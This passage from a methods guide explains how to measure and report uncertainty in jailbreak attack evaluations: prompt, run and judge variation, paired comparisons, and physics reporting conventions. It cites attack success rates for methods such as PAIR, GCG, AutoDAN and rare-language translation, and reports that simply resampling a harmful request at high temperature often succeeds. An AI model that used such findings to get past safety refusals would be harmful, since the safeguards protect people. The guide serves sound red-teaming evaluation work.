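The correct version gives an interval of roughly 33 to 55%. Its standard error of 5.8 percentage points is close to the 5.9 from the planning formula. This is partly luck, because the method understates the variation between so few runs and overstates the interactions. As with any bootstrap over five runs, the interval is too narrow. If run rates follow a bell curve, it covers the true rate a little over 90% of the time, so the t-based interval of 30 to 58% is safer. Nested resampling is more trustworthy with more searches, such as the 18 in Gros and Gleave's design.

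#### Hierarchical models

The main alternative is a hierarchical (mixed-effects) model. The evaluator fits one equation to all the verdicts, with random effects for the drawn factors and fixed effects for the chosen ones. In the running example, prompts, runs and their interactions would have random effects, and each judge would have a fixed effect. The fit gives the size of every component and an interval for each judge's rate.

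Models handle missing verdicts and unequal numbers of runs better than resampling does. They also count each interaction only once, which removes the overlap in the simple sum, but they require assumptions about the shape of the effects. The basic version treats a yes-or-no verdict as a continuous measurement, which can matter when rates are near 0 or 100%. Messing checked this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, by refitting the model in a form designed for yes-or-no outcomes. Differences between questions remained by far the largest component, at about 71% of the variance.

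No model can decide which factors are random. The evaluator makes that decision when writing the equation.

### What particle physicists do

Particle physics has a long-established way of reporting several uncertainties. Junk and Lyons (2020), in *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results*, describe the convention. The abstract of a paper gives the measured value followed by two uncertainties:

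$$\mu\pm\sigma_{\text{stat}}\pm\sigma_{\text{syst}}$$

The statistical uncertainty covers random variation, and the systematic uncertainty covers effects such as an imperfectly calibrated detector. The body of the paper lists each systematic source separately.

Junk and Lyons give several reasons for reporting statistical and systematic uncertainties separately. Readers can judge whether running the experiment for longer would help, because more data reduces the statistical uncertainty but leaves some components of the systematic uncertainty unchanged. The breakdown also affects how a result combines with other measurements, and it helps people reinterpret old results, as when physicists re-evaluated the systematic uncertainties of neutrino measurements from the 1980s.

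Two measurements of the Higgs boson's mass, used as an example in *Uncertainty components in profile likelihood fits* (Pinto, Wu and colleagues, 2023), show how much a total uncertainty can leave out. The uncertainties are in GeV, a unit of mass.

| Measurement | Statistical | Systematic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From decays into two photons | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| From decays into four leptons | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.37 |

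The total uncertainties are nearly the same. But if the systematic parts stayed constant, unlimited data would reduce the first measurement's uncertainty only to 0.34 and the second's to 0.09.

Pinto and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of estimating a source's share by leaving it out and seeing how far the total uncertainty falls. For the two Higgs measurements combined, the shortcut put the systematic part at 0.20, when its actual contribution was 0.16. Leaving out a source changes how much weight each measurement gets, so the shortcut compares two different averages. This problem affects averages that weight several attack studies by their precision, but not a plain average over prompts and runs, because its weights are fixed.

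Physicists combine statistical and systematic uncertainties when they need to. The Particle Data Group (PDG) usually quotes both, then adds them in quadrature to compute averages. For some analyses in which different techniques give different results on the same data, it often prints a range of values instead of an average. The situation is much the same when three judges score the same 500 responses.

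Physicists use a range similar to the judge range. When teams of theorists predict the same quantity with different approximations, experimenters sometimes take the spread of the predictions as the uncertainty. Junk and Lyons note the criticism that the true value may lie outside this spread because the predictions may share errors. The same criticism applies to the judge range of 31 to 53%.

The analogy with physics fails for run-to-run variation, which can count as either statistical or systematic uncertainty. In an evaluation with one run, it behaves like a systematic error because adding prompts doesn't reduce it, but with five runs it behaves like a statistical error. An attack evaluation therefore needs to report this variation separately, under the label "runs", because readers could not tell which of the two physics labels included it.

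Judges may disagree because they apply different definitions of harm, in which case there is no single true attack success rate. Better calibration can't resolve that kind of disagreement, so someone has to choose a definition.

Barlow accepts subjective probabilities for a systematic error when that error is a small part of the total, as it usually is in physics. In the running example, however, the judges account for 77% of the squared total, so the merged interval would mostly reflect a guess about an imaginary population of judges.

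### A rule and its exceptions

A workable rule is to combine drawn factors that affect the estimate of the same target quantity, list chosen factors separately beside them, and always report a total with its parts. In the running example, this means reporting one interval of 30 to 58% for prompts and runs under judge A, the two standard errors it combines (3.5 and 5.0), and the rates of 31% and 53% from judges B and C.

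A factor that would otherwise count as randomly drawn may be fixed for the quantity being estimated. If that quantity is the success rate of the leaked templates from run 4, for example, the run is fixed, so the right interval is the 48 to 68% computed from prompts alone. When each prompt has its own search, the uncertainty computed from prompts already includes the variation between runs. The evaluator should still report how much the overall rate varied between runs, but shouldn't add it to the prompt figure.

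An evaluator with only one run has no estimate of the variation between runs to combine with the prompt interval. The report then gives the prompt interval alone and lists the variation between runs as "not measured", which readers should not take to mean zero.

Uncertainty from judges belongs in the combined interval in two cases: when it comes from a correction based on human labels, and when the target quantity is an average over a population of judges and the evaluator has sampled a good number of them by a stated rule.

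If a decision-maker insists on one figure that includes everything, the evaluator can supply the 12.6, together with the 3.5, 5.0 and 11.1 that produced it, but should not call 44 ± 25 a 95% interval. NIST similarly requires reports of its own measurements to note when the usual multiple of the combined uncertainty gives a level of confidence well away from 95%.

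## Writing up a rate and a comparison

The main result of the running example fits into two sentences:

> Judge A labelled 44% of the responses harmful, averaged over five runs of the attack on the same 100 prompts. The 95% bootstrap interval over prompts was 37 to 51%. Across runs, the rate ranged from 30 to 58%, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Judges B and C labelled 31% and 53% of the same responses harmful.

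An abstract has room for that. In the results section, a table can add what stayed fixed behind each figure, along with the combined interval for prompts and runs:

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Type of figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five sets of templates, judge A | 95% bootstrap interval | 37 to 51% |
| Runs | 100 prompts, settings, judge A | Observed range of five runs | 30 to 58% |
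| Runs | 100 prompts, settings, judge A | Standard deviation of five runs | 11 points |
| Prompts and runs | Settings, judge A | 95% t interval | 30 to 58% |
| Judges | 500 responses | One rate for each named judge | A 44%, B 31%, C 53% |
| Repeated calls to judge A | 500 responses | Not measured | Unknown |

A chart can put the same results on one scale, in percent:

```
             25   30   35   40   45   50   55   60
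             |----|----|----|----|----|----|----|
Prompts                  [------o------]
Runs              x        x x          x     x
Judges             B            A        C
```

The bar shows the 95% interval over prompts, each cross marks one run under judge A, and each letter marks one judge's mean over all runs. Only the uncertainty over prompts is drawn as a bar, because readers tend to read any bar as a confidence interval.

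### Labelling each range

The table gives 30 to 58% twice, with different meanings. One is the lowest and highest of five observed rates, and the other is an interval for the average rate over new runs and similar prompts. They match by coincidence. With twenty runs and the same standard deviation, the observed range would typically span about 41 points, because more runs give more chances of an extreme rate, while the 95% interval for the mean over runs would be about 10 points wide.

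Plus-or-minus signs cause similar confusion. From the same five runs, an evaluator could truthfully write 44 ± 11 (the standard deviation), 44 ± 5 (the standard error) or 44 ± 14 (half the width of the 95% t interval over runs).

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. According to its guidelines, the "factors of variability that the error bars are capturing should be clearly stated". Authors should also explain how they calculated the error bars, state their assumptions, and make clear whether a bar shows a standard deviation or a standard error.

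An author can follow most of this advice and still leave the source of variation unclear. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-KirkPatrick and D'Antoni (2026) answer the checklist question by describing a bootstrap with 10,000 redraws and counting a difference as significant only if its interval excludes zero. In that answer, they mention using several samples and several tasks, but don't specify which of the two the bootstrap redraws.

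Some papers state which sources of uncertainty their intervals omit. *Fair ASR* (2026) compares jailbreaks given the same number of calls to the target model, and computes intervals by resampling the harmful requests 2,000 times. It says these intervals omit "uncertainty from rerunning stochastic attacks, target-model sampling, or judge disagreement". An evaluator with one run and one judge could use almost the same wording.

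*Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about a method for linking attacks by the same adversary on different AI agents. It computes intervals by resampling the recorded sessions, and notes that they "do not rerun data generation, weight selection, or LLM-judge calls". The method's accuracy score was 0.818, with an interval of 0.797 to 0.837. On new data generated by two other language models, the scores were 0.792 and 0.826, the first just below the interval. The new datasets were a tenth as large, so sampling noise could explain the lower score, but the original interval was not meant to cover a change of generator.

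#### Listing judges by name

*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to report results from several judges. The benchmark tests how AI systems respond to indirect expressions of distress and suicidal thoughts. Three judge models scored every response, and the main results are averages over the three. The intervals for those averages are "conditional on the fixed judges and reference policies", and a separate chart shows each judge's rates. Across 30 combinations of system and scoring policy, the highest and lowest judges' rates differed by 0.5 to 7.8 percentage points.

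They also removed each judge in turn, which changed the average by at most 2.13 points. This check understates how much the judges disagree, because removing one of three judges can't move the average by more than a third of the gap between the highest and lowest judges' rates. In the running example, the judges differ by 22 points, but removing judge B raises the average by only about 6, from 42.7% to 48.5%. An evaluator who reports such a check should also report each judge's rate.

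The definition of a good response affected the results more than the choice of judge did. Tan and colleagues built six scoring policies, each modelled on how one mental health practitioner had labelled 30 cases. The same GPT 5.6 Terra responses fully met the standard between 64.8% and 90.5% of the time, depending on which of three peer supporters' policies was applied, partly because some policies are stricter than others. A range over judges who share one definition of harm doesn't include this disagreement. If an evaluator tries several definitions, the results need a separate row in the table.

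### When nobody measured a source

An empty cell or a missing sentence is easy to read as zero. The write-up should state the gap in words:

| Situation | What to write |
|---|---|
| The evaluator ran the search once | "One run; run-to-run variation not measured" |
| One judge scored the responses | "Judge A only; between-judge variation not measured" |
| The judge scored each response once | "One call per response; repeat-call variation not measured" |
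| People labelled no responses | "Judge error not measured on these responses" |
| The attack uses no random numbers | "Not applicable: the attack always produces the same text" |
| The evaluator repeated the search on one target model only | "Measured on model M only: standard deviation 3 points over five runs" |

Sometimes an evaluator can report an upper limit instead of writing "not measured". For example, if the attack runs a separate search for each of 100 prompts, the standard deviation between runs is at most 5 percentage points, and the evaluator can report this limit even after running the attack only once.

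A small extra experiment can measure variation that stored outputs don't show. *Depth, Not Breadth* couldn't determine from its stored outputs how much results would change with new seeds, so it repeated part of the work and reported that variation separately, "rather than implying the intervals are total". In the same paper, one condition broke 67 prompts before an encoding fix, and 61 and 59 in two later rounds of data collection. The paper describes the gap between 61 and 59 as variation between rounds, because the two figures didn't come from repeating one round under a single configuration.

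### The smallest acceptable report

An evaluator who can afford only run 1 and judge A can still write an honest report:

> In one run, judge A labelled the responses to 30 of 100 prompts harmful (30%; 95% Wilson interval over prompts, 22 to 40%). The interval applies to this run's templates. We did one run with one judge, so we did not measure variation between runs or between judges.

The report must also give the exact versions of the target model and judge, the number of attempts per prompt, the size of the search, and whether the prompts shared templates. Its conclusions must not go beyond the data. This result can show that the model is vulnerable to run 1's templates, but not whether the attack is stronger than another one.

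NeurIPS lets authors answer "No" to the checklist question about error bars if they justify it. The checklist's example of a justification is that error bars would require too much computation.

The easiest improvement is to read a random sample of the responses. Nguyen and colleagues did this and found that their phrase search was counting mere translations as successes. Adding a second judge takes more work, and repeating the attack search takes the most, but a study with many conditions can repeat it for only some of them.

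*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) takes this last approach. It tests whether further training restores refusals that researchers had removed from a model. Its main results have bootstrap intervals computed over prompts, including 100 harmful ones. For one condition, the researchers also repeated the training five times with new random seeds, and the model refused 13, 14, 15, 15 and 16% of harmful requests. They report the standard deviation of these rates, 1.1 points, separately from the intervals.

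An evaluator with a tight budget should repeat the condition on which the main conclusion depends, at least three times, and state which condition it was. Readers shouldn't assume that the other conditions are equally stable. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, for example, a genetic search gave fairly consistent results on one target model and erratic ones on another.

### Common faults and how to spot them

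| Fault | How it shows in a paper |
|---|---|
| The error bar has no label | A "±" with no mention of a standard deviation, standard error or interval |
| The prompt interval stands for all uncertainty | A 95% interval in the results and a single seed in the appendix |
| Repeated verdicts count as independent | A sample size of 500 for 100 prompts, with a very narrow interval |
| Rescoring counts as a new run | Several "seeds" with identical or nearly identical rates |
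| The best run stands for a typical run | "Up to 58%", with no number of runs |
| The judge that guided the search also gives the final score | The same model name in the attack settings and the scoring method |
| A symmetric bar includes impossible rates | "2 ± 3%" |
| Unreadable judge replies count as harmless | No count of failed or empty replies |
| The paper averages several judges and omits their separate rates | "A panel of three judges", with one number |

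NeurIPS also asks authors whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance on preliminary or failed ones. A truthful answer can expose the fifth fault by revealing that one published result came from five searches.

Two faults are harder to see. One is applying an ordinary bootstrap to the share of prompts that an attack breaks at least once in many attempts. *Depth, Not Breadth* redraws the prompts, then each prompt's attempts, and warns that the resulting 95% intervals are not calibrated. In a simulation with 100 prompts, 100 attempts per prompt and a 1% chance of success per attempt, the true share was 63.4%, but only 4% of the intervals contained it.

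The cause is a bias in the redraws. If a prompt succeeded once in 100 attempts, that success disappears from about 37% of redraws, while a prompt that never succeeded can't gain one. The redrawn shares in this simulation therefore centre on about 47%. Whenever the intervals missed the true value, they were too low, so they made the attack look weaker than it is.

Over many responses, calling a judge once per response correctly estimates the judge's average verdict, though not whether the judge is right. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that accepting one "harmful" verdict inflates the success rate because a borderline response may get that verdict by luck, but such a response can also be judged "harmless" by luck. Their remedy counts only responses that the judge flags on every call, which makes results more repeatable but measures a stricter quantity. Researchers should therefore report how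 many times they called the judge and how they combined the verdicts.

### Comparing two attacks

Suppose the evaluator also tests another genetic search, attack Y, on the same 100 prompts, and the original attack is now called attack X. The evaluator runs each attack five times, and all three judges score every response. The numbers for Y are invented too.

| Attack | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean, judge A | Mean, judge B | Mean, judge C |
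|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 52% | 41% | 58% | 39% | 44% | 31% | 53% |
| Y | 33% | 40% | 35% | 38% | 34% | 36% | 35% | 40% |

Attack X leads by 8 points under judge A. Before computing an interval for that lead, the evaluator should check whether the two rates measure the same thing.

#### The same quantity for both attacks

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of rates meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two quantities the rates are meant to measure are worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that the rates measure them accurately.

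They explain the first condition with a medical trial. Comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one can't show that the new treatment is better, however large the trial. Jailbreak papers make much the same comparison when they allow one attack hundreds of attempts per prompt and another only one.

Experiments by Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can mislead. Earlier researchers had reported that certain sampling settings make models more vulnerable. The team sampled 49 responses to each of 100 unaltered harmful prompts under each of 49 settings. The success rate of a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, mainly because more prompts moved from almost no chance of success to a small one.

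They then tested an "attack" that only repeats the original request. With 50 responses per prompt at a temperature of 2, it succeeded on 83% of 160 prompts against a version of Llama 2. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreaks on that model, the best reached 88 ± 4% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Even so, the result suggests that much of the success of some elaborate attacks comes from having many attempts.

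A comparison should include a baseline in which the unaltered prompts get as many attempts as the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues recommend both this baseline and one with a single attempt per prompt. In their tests on Llama 2, where a language model judged the responses using a scoring guide, none of 50 unaltered prompts succeeded with one response each, but half succeeded with 100 responses each.

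Comparisons between kinds of harm have a similar problem. If an attack succeeds on 60% of fraud prompts and 30% of weapons prompts, the model may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud prompts may be easier. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

Attacks X and Y pass this first check if they also had similar search budgets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of responses don't guarantee equal computation, because attacks differ in how often they call helper models and judges.

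#### Shared prompts cancel some noise

Some prompts are easy for almost any attack. If the test set happens to contain many of them, the rates for X and Y both rise, and the difference between them changes much less. To use this, the evaluator subtracts the two attacks' average verdicts for each prompt and then bootstraps the 100 differences. With the verdicts under judge A in arrays `X` and `Y`, each with 100 rows for prompts and 5 columns for runs:

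```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
d = X.mean(axis=1) - Y.mean(axis=1)
diffs = [rng.choice(d, size=len(d)).mean() for _ in range(10_000)]
low, high = np.percentile(diffs, [2.5, 97.5])
```

The gain depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the two attacks' rates on the same prompts:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{X-Y}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_X^2+\mathrm{SE}_Y^2-2\rho\,\mathrm{SE}_X\,\mathrm{SE}_Y}$$

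Suppose each attack has a standard error of 3.5 points from the choice of prompts and $\rho$ is 0.63. The difference then has a standard error of 3 points, and the 8-point lead has a 95% interval of about 2 to 14 points. If the attacks had used separate sets of prompts, $\rho$ would be zero, the standard error would be 4.9 points and the interval would be about −2 to 18 points.

For this reason, Gros and Gleave use the same test items for every message format, and *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* redraws the same prompts for the original, altered and retrained models when measuring how much of the change survives.

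Checking whether two separate intervals overlap ignores the pairing. The prompt intervals here, 37 to 51% for X and about 29 to 43% for Y, overlap even though the interval for the difference excludes zero. *Fair ASR* sensibly warns against ranking attacks by small differences when intervals overlap, but overlap alone doesn't show that two attacks are equally strong. *MemForm* similarly warns that its intervals describe variability across the benchmark and are not formal tests between every pair of models.

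#### Separate runs do not cancel

A lucky run of X doesn't make Y luckier, so the variation between runs adds up. Attack X has a standard deviation of 11.1 points and Y has 2.9. The standard error of the difference between the two means is

$$\sqrt{\frac{11.1^2}{5}+\frac{2.9^2}{5}}\approx 5.1$$

The Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives about 4.5 degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.65, so the 95% interval is about −6 to 22 points. Including the prompts as well raises the standard error to 5.9 but lowers the multiplier to 2.3, so the interval is still about −6 to 22 points.

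The interval includes zero, so the lead could be due to luck in the searches. It also includes a lead of 20 points, so the data don't show that the attacks are equally strong.

Pairing runs of X with runs of Y makes sense if the runs share something, such as a random starting population that both attacks use. Otherwise, pairing them by run number gives an arbitrary result, because the run numbers are arbitrary. In the order shown, this pairing gives an interval of about −3 to 19 points. If the best run of X is paired with the worst run of Y, the second best with the second worst, and so on, the interval is about −9 to 25. Giving both searches the same seed doesn't justify pairing, because two different algorithms use the random numbers for different choices.

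Extra runs should go mostly to the less stable attack, X. If the standard deviations stayed the same, ten runs of each attack would give an interval of ± 8 points, while fifteen runs of X and five of Y would give ± 6.6.

#### A shared judge cancels only shared errors

Using the same judge for both attacks seems fair, but it removes judge error only in part. If the judge has the same sensitivity $Se$ and specificity $Sp$ on both attacks, and the true rates are $\theta_X$ and $\theta_Y$, the measured difference is on average

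$$p_X-p_Y=(Se+Sp-1)(\theta_X-\theta_Y)$$

The judge's errors shrink the measured difference but don't change its sign, as long as the judge does better than chance. With judge A's sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 85%, a measured lead of 8 points corresponds to a true lead of 10.7 points.

The result changes if the error rates differ between attacks. Suppose judge A's specificity is still 85% on responses to X but 95% on responses to Y. The corrected rates are then 38.7% for X and 36.5% for Y, and most of the lead disappears.

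A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce different measured success rates when the true rates are the same. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge correctly flags 76% of harmful responses from the first system and 90% from the second, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of harmless ones. A paper should therefore report missed harms and false alarms separately for each attack and target model.

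Such differences do occur. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response but rarely made this error with other models. They also suggest that attacks which append nonsense text may cause the target model to produce garbled answers that judges wrongly flag as harmful. These errors could inflate the measured success rates of those attacks relative to attacks that use plain language.

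In the example, attack X leads attack Y by 8 points under judge A and by 13 under judge C, but trails by 4 under judge B. All three judges scored the same responses, so differences between the runs can't explain the disagreement. Judge A's flag rate was 13 points higher than judge B's on attack X but only 1 point higher on attack Y. If both judges had constant error rates and the same definition of harm, they would put the attacks in the same order, apart from noise in individual verdicts. To find out which judge is more accurate, people could label the responses on which A and B disagree, plus a random sample of the rest to catch mistakes that both judges make.

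### Published reversals

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a reversal from another team's results. That team tested one attack on two models and scored the responses with two judges:

| Judge | Success on Claude Haiku | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Sonnet looks 16 points more vulnerable than Haiku under the first judge, but Haiku looks 28 points more vulnerable under the second. Haiku's rate is 40 points higher under the second judge while Sonnet's is slightly lower, so the second judge can't simply be more lenient. The table compares target models, but changing the judge can also change how attacks rank.

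Nguyen and colleagues found this when they ran eight attacks on three target models with 50 requests each and scored the results with three procedures. The rates below come from adding up their results over the three targets:

| Attack | Search for refusal phrases | Trained classifier | Language model with scoring guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
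| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Repeated rewriting | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN (genetic search) | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Harmful examples placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |

Translation falls from first place to last, and persuasion rises from seventh to first. The rank correlation between the first and last columns is about −0.46, so a high rank in one tends to go with a low rank in the other. The classifier gives translation a far higher rate than the language model does and fictional scenarios a far lower one, so it is not consistently stricter or more lenient.

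The judges may not account for all of this. Four of the attacks produced several responses per request, and the procedures chose among them differently. The phrase search counted a success if any response passed, the classifier scored one response that another model had selected, and the language model took the highest score. The other four attacks (fictional scenarios, GCG, AutoDAN and harmful examples) produced one response per request. The phrase search and the language model rank these four in a fairly similar order, but the classifier moves fictional scenarios from joint first to last. Selection among responses can't explain that change.

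The language model in the last column also wrote the persuasive texts, which may have helped persuasion rank first. Nguyen and colleagues didn't repeat the complete experiment or check the judges independently, so the table doesn't establish a true ranking. It does show that a ranking from any one of these procedures isn't reliable by itself. Vicuna had the highest overall success rate of the three target models under all three procedures. A paper with several judges should identify which of its conclusions hold under every judge.

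### Wording the conclusion

The data on X and Y support some statements and not others:

| Statement | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| On these prompts, judge A flagged more responses to X than to Y | 44% and 36% | True as a description |
| These templates from X would also beat these from Y on similar prompts, under judge A | 95% interval over prompts, 2 to 14 points | Supported |
| X is the stronger search on average, under judge A | 95% interval over runs, −6 to 22 points | Not established |
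| X varies more from run to run | Standard deviations of 11.1 and 2.9 points | Supported, if run rates follow a bell curve |
| X draws out more harmful responses than Y | +8, −4 and +13 points under judges A, B and C | Depends on the judge |

The fourth statement matters when an attacker can run a search several times and keep the best templates. Under judge A, the best of five runs reached 58% for X and 40% for Y.

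The differences under judges B and C are also uncertain. If they vary as much as the difference under judge A, their intervals for prompts and runs are about −18 to 10 points under B and −1 to 27 points under C. The data therefore don't show that Y is stronger under judge B either.

A paper could report the comparison like this:

> On the same 100 prompts, attack X had a success rate of 44% and attack Y had 36% under judge A (means of five runs each). The 95% interval for the 8-point difference is 2 to 14 points for variation across prompts, with the ten sets of templates held fixed, and −6 to 22 points for variation across runs, with the prompts held fixed. The difference is −4 points under judge B and +13 points under judge C. These results do not establish which attack is stronger in general.

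Other researchers can check or extend such a comparison only if they have the individual verdicts. They can't use the published means alone to pair the prompts, compare a third attack in the same way or find the responses on which the judges disagree. Nguyen and colleagues' list of minimum records includes the outcome for each request, failed calls, retries and judge outputs that the software couldn't interpret. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because earlier studies had not logged data in enough detail to reanalyse.
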